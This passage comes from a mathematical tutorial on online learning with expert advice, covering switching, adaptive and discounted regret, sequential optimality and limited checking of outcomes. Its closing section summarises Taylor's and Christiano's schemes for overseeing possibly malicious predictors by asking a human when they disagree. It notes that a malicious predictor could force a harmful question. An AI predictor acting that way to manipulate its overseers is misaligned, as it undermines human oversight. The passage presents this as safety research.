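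About half of the 533 comes from not knowing when the switches happen. An agent that knew the times could restart Hedge at each switch, for a bound of at most 263. Even then, switches make some increase in regret unavoidable. If coin tosses determine the losses of ten advisors, the luckiest advisor in each sixth of the run has a total loss about 31 below average, so every strategy has an expected switching regret of at least 188. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gokcesu and Kozat, 2022) proves a general lower bound that gives 150 in this case.

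To set $\alpha$ and $\eta$, the agent has to guess the number of switches. If it sets them for five switches and there are none, its regret guarantee is 301, compared with 107 under the right settings. If there are twenty, the guarantee is 1,230, compared with 981. These increases seem tolerable, at least next to what Hedge can lose after a single switch.

Frequent switches are a more serious problem. With one switch every hundred rounds, the bound is 0.20 per round, and it stays near that level however long the run is, because the number of switches grows in proportion to its length. The average regret approaches zero only if switches become rarer over time.

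### Guarantees for every interval

Another way to handle change is to require low regret on every interval, or unbroken stretch of rounds, without specifying the number of switches. Adaptive regret is the largest regret on any interval, measured against the advisor that did best on that interval.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out a weakness in this definition. The whole run is an interval, so adaptive regret is at least as large as ordinary regret, and any bound on it has to grow with $\sqrt{T}$. With ten coin-tossing advisors and 10,000 rounds, the bound cannot be below 77. But a bound of 77 guarantees nothing on an interval of 77 rounds, because the agent could lose every round and still meet it.

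*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) therefore defines strongly adaptive regret separately for each interval length $\tau$, as the largest regret on any interval of exactly $\tau$ rounds. An algorithm is strongly adaptive if, for every $\tau$, this regret is at most the best regret that an agent could guarantee in a run of only $\tau$ rounds, multiplied by a factor that grows like a power of $\log T$. Such an algorithm also has low switching regret, because the agent's regret towards a sequence of advisors is the sum of its regrets on the intervals between switches.

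Their algorithm runs several copies of Hedge that start at different times. One copy restarts every round, another every 2 rounds, another every 4, and so on. A second layer of weights, much like Hedge's, chooses which copy to follow. The weights in recently started copies don't depend on the advisors' older results, so after a change these copies soon do better than the rest and gain weight. At round 10,000 only 14 copies are active. Any interval of rounds can be divided into a small number of copies' lifetimes.

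The constants are large, though. For ten advisors at round 10,000, Daniely and colleagues' bound is nearly 400 times $\sqrt{\tau}$. This exceeds $\tau$ for every interval up to 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing in a run of that length. The theorem shows that the regret grows at the right rate, but the bound would be informative only in a much longer run.

Fixed share does far better if the agent can name the longest interval it cares about. With ten advisors, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.80, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' regret bound is 19.9 on every interval of up to 100 rounds. A fresh run of Hedge over exactly 100 rounds has a bound of 10.7, so not knowing when the interval starts less than doubles the bound. With the same settings, however, fixed share's bound on regret against a single advisor over all 10,000 rounds is 1,123, about ten times Hedge's.

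These guarantees all require full feedback. Daniely and colleagues prove that with bandit feedback, no algorithm can be strongly adaptive or even guarantee regret that grows like $\tau^{0.99}$. An advisor that the agent has stopped following can become excellent for a few hundred rounds without any change in what the agent sees. To notice in time, the agent would have to keep testing the advisors it has rejected, and those tests would add too much regret during the long periods when nothing changes.

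### Letting old losses fade

Past-discounted regret replaces the sharp edges of an interval with weights that fade by a discount factor $\gamma$ per round, counting back from the latest one:

$$\max_i \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,T-t}\,\bigl(\ell_t(i_t) - \ell_t(i)\bigr).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the total weight is at most 100, and so is the agent's loss on this measure.

Hedge needs only a small change to base each advisor's weight on its discounted past loss instead of its total loss. The agent raises every weight to the power $\gamma$ before each update. In the two-advisor example, A's lead at the swap is then 100 instead of 1,000, and B catches up after 69 rounds.

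Chernov and Zhdanov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, analyse a version of this algorithm whose learning rate varies over time. They prove that its past-discounted regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1-\gamma}}$$

after every round. For ten advisors and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 15.2 out of 100. Their theorem also lets the discount factor vary from round to round. An agent could keep it at 1 most of the time and lower it sharply on the day a provider announces a new model, which amounts to a partial restart. This discounts the records of all the advisors, however, including those that haven't changed.

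The agent can get a smaller bound if it cares about its past-discounted regret at only one moment and knows that moment in advance. It can then multiply each round's loss by the weight the round will have at that moment and run Hedge on the weighted losses. The proof for Hedge gives a bound of 7.6 out of 100. But the weights are wrong at any other time, and Chernov and Zhdanov point out that the textbook theorem for this kind of discounting has the same limitation.

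Past-discounted regret is also what NormalHedge, the algorithm inside HedgeSpec, was originally for. Freund and Hsu (2008), in *A new Hedging algorithm and its application to inferring latent random variables*, base an advisor's weight on the agent's past-discounted regret towards it, $R_i$. The weight is

$$R_i \, e^{(1-\gamma) R_i^2/8}$$

if $R_i$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the agent ignores every advisor with a worse discounted record than its own. An ignored advisor returns as soon as its record overtakes the agent's. The formula doesn't contain the number of advisors, whereas Hedge's best learning rate depends on it.

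Freund and Hsu measure payoffs from −1 to 1. For losses from 0 to 1, their bound halves to $\sqrt{2\ln(2.32N)/(1-\gamma)}$. With ten advisors, their proof holds only for discount factors above 0.9996, so it does not cover 0.99. At 0.9999, where the weights add up to 10,000, their bound is 251, compared with 152 for Chernov and Zhdanov's algorithm.

NormalHedge did better in simulations than this comparison suggests. Freund and Hsu simulated up to 1,000 advisors and replaced all the good ones every 1,000 rounds. NormalHedge had lower regret than Hedge when the good advisors were numerous and clearly better than the rest. A more aggressive version, for which they have no proof, beat Hedge in every simulation.

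### Discounted regret as an average over intervals

An agent often doesn't know how quickly its advisors will change, so it cannot tell which discount factor to use. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026) remove the need to choose one. They show that past-discounted regret towards a fixed advisor is a weighted average of ordinary regrets on the intervals ending now.

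Let $r_t$ be the agent's loss minus the advisor's loss in round $t$, and let $R_\tau$ be the sum of these differences over the last $\tau$ rounds. Write $w_k = \gamma^k$ for the weight of the round $k$ steps back, and set $w_T = 0$, since the run has no round that far back. The identity is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} w_k\, r_{T-k} \; = \; \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (w_{\tau-1} - w_\tau)\, R_\tau .$$

To prove it, pick the round $k$ steps back and collect its coefficients on the right. That round belongs to the last $\tau$ rounds whenever $\tau$ is at least $k+1$, so its total coefficient is

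$$(w_k - w_{k+1}) + (w_{k+1} - w_{k+2}) + \dots + (w_{T-1} - w_T) = w_k ,$$

because everything between the first and last terms cancels. This is also its coefficient on the left. The differences $w_{\tau-1} - w_\tau$ are never negative and add up to $w_0 = 1$, so the right-hand side is an average.

We can check the identity on the bakery's five days. The agent's loss minus B's was −0.4, 0.8, 0, −0.3 and 0.6, so with a discount factor of 0.5 the discounted sum is 0.525. The regrets towards B over the last one, two, three, four and five days are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.7. Their average, using the identity's weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, is also 0.525.

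The average length of these intervals equals the total weight. If $r_t = 1$ in every round, then $R_\tau = \tau$, so the right-hand side becomes the average length and the left-hand side becomes the sum of the weights. With a discount factor of 0.99 over many rounds, the average length is therefore about 100.

Now suppose a strongly adaptive algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $c\sqrt{\tau}$ on every interval of $\tau$ rounds. Its past-discounted regret is at most the average of $c\sqrt{\tau}$ over the intervals. The square root is concave, so this is no more than $c$ times the square root of the average length:

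$$\text{past-discounted regret} \;\le\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}} .$$

The algorithm doesn't use $\gamma$, so the bound holds for all discount factors at once. The proof also works for any other weights that start at 1 and never increase towards the past.

The generality makes the bound loose in practice. Yang and colleagues' best constant for general convex losses is about 81 at round 10,000, even with the scale of the losses set to 1. For a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is then 812, although the agent cannot lose more than the total weight of 100. The bound drops below the total weight only for discount factors above about 0.99985.

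| Method | Bound, out of a total weight of 100 | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on weighted losses | 7.6 | One round, chosen in advance |
| Discounted Hedge (Chernov and Zhdanov) | 15.2 | Every round |
| Fixed share (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues) | 19.9 | Every round, for all discount factors up to 0.99 |
| Strongly adaptive algorithm (Yang and colleagues) | 812 | Round 10,000, for all discount factors at once |

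*Past-discounted regret at a discount factor of 0.99. The first three rows are for ten advisors.*

### Why discounted regret does not vanish

Chernov and Zhdanov's bound of 15.2 is the same after a thousand rounds as after a million. When all rounds have equal weight, the total weight grows faster than the regret, but a discount factor of 0.99 keeps the total weight from exceeding 100. The agent keeps gaining experience, but its old successes lose weight as fast as new rounds add it.

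A better algorithm could lower the bound of 15.2, but not to zero. *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs* (Andoni and Panigrahy, 2013) derives the smallest regret that an agent can guarantee at all times against two advisors who always disagree. Converted to losses from 0 to 1, this regret is about $0.46/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, apart from a term that stays bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a discount factor of 0.99, it is 4.6 out of 100, compared with Chernov and Zhdanov's bound of 8.3 for two advisors. If ten advisors toss coins, the luckiest has a discounted loss about 5.5 below average, and no strategy can avoid that regret either.

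The average can therefore become small only if the discount factor is close to 1.

| Discount factor | Total weight | Bound for ten advisors | Bound divided by total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 15.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 48 | 0.048 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 152 | 0.015 |

The agent would need a discount factor of about 0.99995 to match Hedge's guarantee of at most 0.011 regret per round over 10,000 rounds. It would then take about 950 rounds to abandon advisor A in the first example, only slightly fewer than Hedge's 1,000.

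## When the agent discounts the future

Past-discounted regret reviews how an agent has done lately. A business that relies on advisors usually cares more about what is still to come, and it values next week's profit above the same profit in ten years. Future-discounted regret measures this. Seen from round $t_0$, it is

$$\max_i \; (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\,\bigl(\ell_{t_0+k}(i_{t_0+k}) - \ell_{t_0+k}(i)\bigr).$$

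The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the weights to sum to 1, so the regret cannot exceed 1.

Suppose an agent follows a useless advisor for its first 100 rounds, with a loss of 1 in each, and then follows one with a loss of 0. After 10,000 rounds, its time-average regret is only 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future-discounted regret measured from round 1 is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, because the first 100 rounds carry 63% of the weight. If the 100 bad rounds came at the end instead, the time-average regret would still be 0.01, but the future-discounted regret would be practically zero measured from round 1 and 0.63 measured from round 9,901. A discounted guarantee therefore has to specify the round from which it holds.

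### Why the guarantee cannot vanish

Take two advisors who always disagree, and let a fair coin decide in every round which of them is right. Every strategy then has an expected discounted loss of one half. Each advisor's discounted loss is also one half on average, but it varies with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}},$$

which is 0.035 at a discount factor of 0.99. The luckier advisor ends up about 0.8 standard deviations below one half, so the agent has an expected regret of about 0.028.

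This is as true from round 1,000,000 as from round 1, because experience doesn't help predict a fair coin. Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2016), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses*, cite a more general theorem from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook: regret stays above zero whenever the weights of all future rounds have a finite sum.

Hedge comes fairly close to this limit from the first round. As in the previous section, the agent can run Hedge on weighted losses, here with a weight of $\gamma^{t-1}$ for round $t$ and a learning rate of $\sqrt{8(1-\gamma^2)\ln N}$. The bound that Kamble and colleagues give for this version, scaled so that the weights sum to 1, is

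$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}}.$$

For two advisors and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.042. Both it and the 0.028 from the coins shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so reducing regret to a tenth requires a horizon a hundred times as long.

Kamble and colleagues also computed nearly optimal strategies numerically. For two opposed advisors and a discount factor of 0.9, they found that the smallest regret an agent can guarantee is at most 0.093. The coin example shows that it is at least 0.092, so a fair coin forces nearly as much regret on the agent as the worst opponent would.

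A discount factor can also represent the chance that an arrangement lasts another round. If a provider has a 1% chance of withdrawing an AI system each day, a user who values all days equally should still give tomorrow 0.99 of today's weight. The agent can then measure its regret against the advisor with the lowest expected loss, which leads back to the formula above, or against the best advisor over the rounds that actually took place. Gravin, Peres and Sivan solved the second version for two advisors, and Kamble and colleagues point out that its optimal regret is higher, at 0.115 instead of 0.093 for a discount factor of 0.9.

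### A rule the agent would want to keep

The version of Hedge with the 0.042 bound hardly changes its probabilities after round 1,000, which is a serious defect. By round 1,001 it multiplies each loss by 0.00004, and the discounted losses from then on add up to less than 0.005. If advisors A and B swap after 1,000 rounds, as in the previous section, and never swap back, the agent follows A forever. Its future-discounted regret is then almost exactly 1 when measured from round 1,001, although it is still almost zero when measured from round 1.

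In round 1, the agent had good reason to neglect round 1,001. But when round 1,001 arrives, the agent no longer discounts it and would change its rule if it could. Economists call a plan dynamically consistent if the agent never later wants to abandon it in this way.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009), in *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*, call a strategy sequentially $\varepsilon$-optimal if its expected discounted future payoff is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best advisor's, from every round and after every history. These include histories that the strategy itself would never produce. If a user ignores the strategy for a month and follows a hunch, the guarantee must still hold from the day she returns to it.

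The requirement makes sense only if the future is open-ended. An agent that knows round 10,000 is the last has no later round in which to use what it learns there. With two opposed advisors, the lowest expected regret it can guarantee for that round is one half, whatever happened in the earlier rounds.

### Adapting too slowly and too fast

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk explain what such a strategy needs with two advisors, one who always forecasts sun and one who always forecasts rain.

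Suppose the sun shines for 1,000 days and then it rains forever. Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching follows each advisor with probability proportional to the agent's average regret towards it, and ignores advisors towards which the regret is negative. After 1,000 sunny days, the regret towards "rain" is so negative that it takes 1,000 rainy days to return to zero, and the agent forecasts sun on all of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future-discounted regret from the first rainy day is above 0.999. More patient agents do just as badly after longer sunny spells, such as 100,000 days for a discount factor of 0.9999.

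The usual form of Hedge fails for the same reason, as its slow recovery after a swap in the previous section suggests. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2017) later prove a general version of this result in *Dynamic Benchmark Targeting*. It covers every rule that treats the advisors alike, never penalises an advisor for doing better, and lets a long enough record outweigh any given number of recent rounds. However patient the agent is, there are histories after which such a rule's regret from that round on is arbitrarily close to one half or above it. An agent that chooses between the two advisors by tossing a coin every day never has an expected regret above one half, so in the worst case these rules gain nothing from the record.

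The opposite mistake is to forget too quickly. Suppose each day is sunny with probability 2/3, independently of the others. The best policy is to forecast sun every day, which is right two thirds of the time. An agent that follows whichever advisor was right yesterday is right on only 5/9 of days, a regret of 0.11. Following the majority of the last 3 days lowers the regret to 0.086, and using the last 21 days lowers it to 0.019. The regret never reaches zero with a fixed memory, because a run of rainy days will eventually mislead the agent. More patience doesn't help either, since the same loss recurs throughout the future.

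So the memory must lengthen without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, while becoming an ever smaller fraction of the horizon.

### Regret matching with a fading record

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's solution in 2009 was to apply regret matching to a discounted record. The agent keeps one number per advisor, its discounted past regret, and updates it after each round with a second factor $\beta$, which sets how fast the record fades:

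$$D_t(i) = \beta\, D_{t-1}(i) + (1-\beta)\bigl(\ell_t(i_t) - \ell_t(i)\bigr).$$

In the next round, the agent follows each advisor whose regret $D_t(i)$ is positive with probability proportional to that regret, and never follows the others. If no regret is positive, it may follow any advisor.

After the five days of the bakery example in the first section, with $\beta = 0.5$, the discounted regrets are 0.21 towards A, 0.26 towards B and −0.07 towards C. On the sixth day the owner would follow A with probability 45%, B with probability 55% and C not at all. With equal weights on all five days, the total regrets are 0, 0.7 and −0.2, and she would follow B with certainty. Discounting raises the regret towards A because A had a low loss on the fifth day.

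The proof first shows that the past regrets stay small. Suppose they are 0.3 towards one advisor and 0.1 towards another, so the agent follows the first with probability 75%. If the first then has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1, the agent's expected loss is 0.25, which means a new regret of 0.25 towards the first and −0.75 towards the second. Multiplying each advisor's new regret by its old one and adding the results gives 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0. The sum is zero whatever the losses are. Geometrically, the expected new regrets are at right angles to the old ones, so they add nothing in the direction of the existing regret.

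As a result, each round multiplies the sum of the squared positive regrets by $\beta^2$ and then adds, in expectation, at most $4N(1-\beta)^2$. The sum therefore settles at or below roughly $2N(1-\beta)$, which is small when the agent has a long memory, with $\beta$ close to 1.

The second part of the proof turns a statement about the past into one about the future. Each discounted past regret that the agent will record from now on is a mixture of regrets still to come and a fading remainder of the old record. Averaging these future records with the weights $\gamma^k$ gives the future-discounted regret, plus an error that depends on how long the old record takes to fade. The main part of the resulting bound is

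$$\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{2(1-\beta) + \frac{1-\gamma}{2(1-\beta)}}.$$

The first term under the root is the cost of reacting to noise, and the second is the cost of carrying an outdated record. They are equal at $1-\beta = \tfrac12\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. With the next largest term included, the bound is then approximately

$$\sqrt{2N}\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4} + 2\sqrt{1-\gamma}.$$

The regret bound goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. This proves the main theorem, which states that for any $\varepsilon$, every sufficiently patient agent can choose $\beta$ to make this rule sequentially $\varepsilon$-optimal.

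Because of the fourth root, an agent has to lengthen its horizon by about half to lower the bound by 10%. With two advisors and a discount factor of 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 rounds, the best memory is about 170 rounds, and the bound is 0.22. At 0.999999 the bound is 0.065. For 0.99999 the table in the 2009 paper has 0.189, apparently a misprint, since the formula gives 0.119. At 0.99 the bound is 0.84, which is worse than the 0.5 that a coin toss between the two advisors guarantees. The rule has a better guarantee than the coin toss only for discount factors above about 0.998.

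Schlag and Zapechelnyuk also consider an agent that sees the losses imperfectly. Suppose the observed loss is 90% true loss and 10% error. If the errors are the same on average for every advisor, the bound rises by only 11%. Errors that favour one advisor over another are a much bigger problem. If they can do so by as much as the whole range from 0 to 1, the bound rises by a further 0.11, and this increase doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

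### Random windows

The 2017 paper replaces regret matching with a rule with a much lower regret bound. In each round the agent draws a number $k$ at random from 0 to $m-1$, computes Hedge's probabilities from only the last $k$ rounds, and follows an advisor drawn with those probabilities. For two advisors and a discount factor of 0.9999, the recommended settings are $m = 518$ and a learning rate of 0.104.

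A window of fixed length would be simpler, but an opponent who knows the length can arrange the losses in a cycle that keeps the agent's regret up, however long the window is. Restarting Hedge at fixed intervals avoids this trap but has a weakness of its own, because the opponent can change the best advisor halfway to the next restart. Random windows leave nothing to time an attack by. Their bound is

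$$\tfrac{3}{4}\bigl(2(1-\gamma)\ln N\bigr)^{1/3} + \tfrac{7}{96}\bigl(2(1-\gamma)\ln N\bigr)^{2/3},$$

so the fourth root has become a cube root, and the number of advisors enters only through its logarithm.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk illustrate the regret bound with a retailer who restocks every morning and pays to store leftover stock overnight. The retailer is choosing between filling the shelves to a fixed level every day and doing so only when stock has fallen below a threshold. At an annual interest rate of 5%, the daily discount factor is 0.999863, and the bound is 4.3% of the difference between the highest and lowest possible daily profit. For ten policies, it is 6.5%. If the retailer restocks less often, the bound for two policies is 8.3% with weekly restocking and 13.7% with monthly restocking.

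The interest rate is the same in all three cases and gives a horizon of about 20 years, but the number of decisions within it falls from 7,300 to 1,040 to 240. A business with a discount factor of 0.99 per day would be extraordinarily impatient, since it would value a profit one year away at less than 3% of the same profit today. That discount factor would be about right for an arrangement that has a 1% chance of ending each day.

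The paper requires that neither the outcomes nor the advice depend on the agent's earlier choices. Without this condition, one early mistake could lower all later payoffs, and no rule could guarantee small regret.

### Reading the interval identity forwards

Fixed share, the algorithm from the previous section that returns a small part of every advisor's weight to a common pool, does even better for patient agents. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk do not consider it. The following argument is derived from bounds already given, not quoted from a paper.

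The identity that turned past-discounted regret into an average over intervals ending now works equally well for intervals that start now. Let $R_\tau$ be the agent's regret towards a given advisor over the next $\tau$ rounds. Then

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t_0+k} \;=\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\tau-1} R_\tau ,$$

where $r_t$ is again the agent's loss minus the advisor's. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\tau-1}$ add up to 1, and the average length of the intervals is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

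A strongly adaptive algorithm has a regret of at most $c\sqrt{\tau}$ on every interval, so its future-discounted regret is at most about $c\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ for all discount factors at once, the same rate as the lower bound from the coins. However, $c$ grows with the logarithm of the round in which an interval ends, and the intervals here end at different points in the future, whereas those used when looking back all end now and share one value of $c$. The guarantee therefore weakens very slowly in later rounds, and no single $\varepsilon$ works for all of them. With Daniely and colleagues' large constant, the bound at round 10,000 and a discount factor of 0.99 would be about 40, although the regret cannot exceed 1.

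Fixed share has neither problem. Its regret on any interval of $\tau$ rounds, whenever it starts, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (\tau-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta\tau}{8}.$$

This grows linearly with $\tau$, so its average over the intervals is its value at the average length. For ten advisors and a discount factor of 0.99, that value is 19.9, as in the previous section. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ bounds the future-discounted regret by 0.199, from every round and after every history. The bound for random windows in the same case is 0.278.

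With $\alpha = 1-\gamma$ and the best learning rate, the bound for fixed share is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\left(\ln\frac{N}{1-\gamma} + 1\right)}.$$

The table compares the bounds for two advisors. Discounted Hedge is the version from the previous section that sets its weights from past losses, counting older losses less. Its bound in the table is the forward-looking one that Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove.

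| Method | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Holds from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy can guarantee less than | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.003 | – |
| Hedge on weighted losses | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.004 | Round 1 only |
| Fixed share | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Every round |
| Random windows (2017) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Every round |
| Discounted Hedge | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | Every round |
| Regret matching with a fading record (2009) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.22 | Every round |

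*Future-discounted regret for two advisors at three discount factors.*

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk left open how small the regret of the best possible rule could be. The first row gives a partial answer, because the regret that the coins force is a lower bound for every rule. Fixed share exceeds this bound by a factor that grows only with the square root of a logarithm, but the factor is still between six and nine at these discount factors.

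### A lower regret can mean a higher loss

Being more patient can weaken what low regret guarantees, because the discount factor also changes the benchmark. Suppose 1,000 sunny days alternate with 1,000 rainy ones. Over a very long horizon, each of the two constant advisors is right half the time, so an agent with no regret can still be wrong half the time. For an agent with a horizon of 100 days, the best advisor at the start of a spell is right on nearly every day that counts. If this agent's regret is 0.18, it is right far more often than the patient agent has to be to have no regret.

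Schlag and Zapechelnyuk therefore suggest that even someone who cares only about the long-run average might do well to choose a discount factor below 1. They don't say how to choose it. If the factor is too low, the benchmark is demanding but unreachable, as the first column of the table shows. The right value depends on how often the best advisor changes, which the agent doesn't know.

### When average and discounted value agree

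Whether a time-average guarantee helps an agent that discounts depends on how the agent's horizon changes over time. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares two ways of valuing the same infinite sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. One is the average of the first $m$ rewards, as $m$ grows. The other is the discounted sum of all rewards from round $k$ on, divided by the total remaining weight, as $k$ grows. The discount weights can be any that never increase and have a finite sum. Hutter proves that if both values converge, their limits are equal. After rescaling, this result also applies to the agent's regret relative to any one advisor.

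However, the average reward can converge even when the discounted value does not. For example, if the reward is 1 for one round, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next three, 0 for the next four, and so on, the average approaches 1/2. But with a constant discount factor, the discounted value never converges, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. It is close to 1 at the start of each long run of ones and close to 0 at the start of each long run of zeros. If the discounted value does converge under a constant factor, the average reward converges to the same limit.

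This also explains why time-average regret can vanish in the coin example while discounted regret cannot. If an agent tosses its own coin, its average regret towards each advisor goes to zero, but its discounted regret towards each advisor keeps fluctuating around zero without converging. At any moment, the advisor that is about to be lucky determines the agent's overall discounted regret.

Hutter recommends giving round $k$ a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$, which makes the agent more farsighted as it ages. In round 100, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 100 rounds, and in round 10,000, half lies in the next 10,000. Hutter finds this plausible for people too, who at age $k$ seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. Under this discount, if either of the two limits exists, so does the other.

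This agent doesn't change its plans as its horizon changes, because each weight belongs to a particular round. The relative importance of rounds 5,000 and 6,000 is the same whenever the agent compares them. An agent that always looks a fixed number of rounds ahead can keep postponing what it planned to do. In Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, worth $(k-1)/k$ in round $k$. If it considers only the present round and the next one, waiting one more round always looks better, so it never collects anything. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, it would collect 0.9 in round 10.

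Hedge can still have high discounted regret when the horizon grows, because its guarantee only bounds the average regret from above and doesn't make it converge. The agent that has seen 1,000 sunny days when permanent rain begins gets nearly all of its next 1,000 forecasts wrong. Under Hutter's discount, those forecasts carry half of the remaining weight, so the agent's regret is about 0.5. The result is the same whatever the agent's age when the rain begins.

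A strongly adaptive algorithm does benefit. From round $k$, the intervals in the forward identity now have an average length of $k+1$, and the same derivation gives a future-discounted regret of about $c/\sqrt{k+1}$. This regret goes to zero because $c$ grows only with the logarithm of the round number. With Daniely and colleagues' constants, the bound would fall below 1 only after several hundred thousand rounds.

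## When only some of the advice can be checked

When every check of an outcome uses resources, the agent has a limited number of queries and must decide which rounds to use them on.

### Checking at random

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi leave this decision to a biased coin. An agent that can afford $m$ checks in $T$ rounds checks each round with probability $\varepsilon = m/T$, after it has acted. A check reveals the right answer and therefore the loss of every advisor. The agent divides these losses by $\varepsilon$, much as EXP3 divides a loss by the probability of seeing it, and updates its weights as Hedge does. After an unchecked round it changes nothing. Its expected regret is at most

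$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

Hedge's own proof gives a bound half this size. Dividing every loss by the same $\varepsilon$ only rescales the learning rate, so the agent is running ordinary Hedge on the checked rounds. The bound on those rounds is $\sqrt{(m/2)\ln N}$, and multiplying by $T/m$ to cover all the rounds gives $T\sqrt{\ln N/(2m)}$.

| Checks | Textbook bound | Bound from Hedge's proof | Hedge's bound per round |
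|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,146 | 1,073 | 0.107 |
| 500 | 960 | 480 | 0.048 |
| 2,000 | 480 | 240 | 0.024 |

*Expected regret for ten advisors and 10,000 rounds.*

With 250 checks, the regret bound is 679. EXP3 has the same bound, but it uses the loss of the advisor it followed in all 10,000 rounds. Far fewer checks are needed because each one scores all ten advisors at once.

Four times as many checks only halve the regret, and no method can improve on this rate. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) prove this with matching upper and lower bounds in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, where "label" is the machine learning term for the right answer. The difficulty is that the worse advisor can look better by chance. If two advisors always disagree, and one is right 52.5% of the time and the other 47.5%, the worse one will still have the better record after 100 checks about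 three times in ten. Following it for 10,000 rounds would then lead to about 500 more mistakes than following the better one.

The bound also helps in choosing how many checks to buy. If a check costs as much as the worst possible loss in a round, the checking costs plus the regret bound reach a minimum of 920 at about 307 checks. If a check costs a tenth as much, the minimum is at about 1,420 checks.

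These bounds are on expected regret, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for single runs is much weaker. With 2,000 checks and a 1% chance of failure, the single-run bound is 4,542, or 0.45 per round. They also prove that time-average regret can approach zero if the number of checks grows faster than $\log T \log\log T$. With logarithms to base 2, this expression is about 50 at 10,000 rounds and only 146 at a billion. But the result holds only in the limit, since 146 checks give a bound of 0.09 per round however long the run is.

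The advisors must not be able to predict the coin. Suppose the agent instead checks every hundredth round, and advisor A is right in those rounds and wrong in all the others, while B is the opposite. A passes every check, so the agent soon follows A nearly all the time, and its regret exceeds 9,000. With random checks, about 99 of every 100 would show A to be wrong. This can happen even if A isn't malicious. For example, a bakery that checks its forecasts only on Mondays will end up following the advisor that forecasts Mondays best, even if that advisor does worse on other days.

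An agent that wants to change advisors rarely can keep the same one until the next check, so it changes advisors at most as many times as it checks. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that the bound on expected regret still holds if the losses are fixed in advance. But an opponent who sees which advisor is in use could exploit the time between checks.

### Checking where advisors disagree

If the advisors usually agree, most random checks fall on rounds where they agree, and those checks cannot help the agent choose between them. Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* avoids this waste. In her problem, several predictors forecast how a person would answer a question. One of them is good, but nobody knows which, and the others may be malicious.

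The system answers questions one at a time as they arrive. If the predictors that have scored well so far agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, gives the person's answer, and scores each predictor on its forecast.

In the simplest case, one of $N$ predictors always matches the person. The system queries the person only when the remaining predictors disagree, and it discards any predictor that was wrong. Two predictors that disagree cannot both be right, so each query removes at least one. The system therefore makes at most $N-1$ queries and never gives a wrong answer. With ten predictors, that is at most nine queries, however many questions there are. A malicious predictor can force a query by disagreeing, but only once. With the same ten predictors, the majority rule from the section on full feedback can make up to three mistakes, while this system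 makes none.

Discarding predictors after one mismatch with the person is dangerous if the good predictor is very good but not perfect. A predictor that matches the person on 99% of disputed questions has an even chance of being discarded within 69 of them. This is presumably why Taylor uses scores. She hopes the system will not need many queries in general, but doesn't prove it.

Taylor's scheme refines a proposal by Paul Christiano, in which the system searches for questions on which the predictors disagree and puts those to the person. She worries that a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree on a strange question that does harm when someone asks it. If the system takes questions only as they arise, the predictor has to wait for a suitable one. But a disagreement may then come up when there is no time to ask the person. Taylor suggests predicting which questions are likely to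 arise and settling some disagreements ahead of time, using a search too weak for a predictor to steer.

Castro, Hellström and van Erven prove regret guarantees for yes-or-no predictions without a perfect advisor in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*. Their algorithm chooses which rounds to check. It checks often enough to keep the best possible worst-case regret, which can mean checking nearly every round. If one advisor is better than the rest by a steady margin $\Delta$, the number of checks over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt{T}/\Delta^2$. For 10,000 rounds, this expression is about 1,100 when the margin is 0.3 but 10,000 when the margin is 0.1, so with the smaller margin the saving appears only in longer runs.

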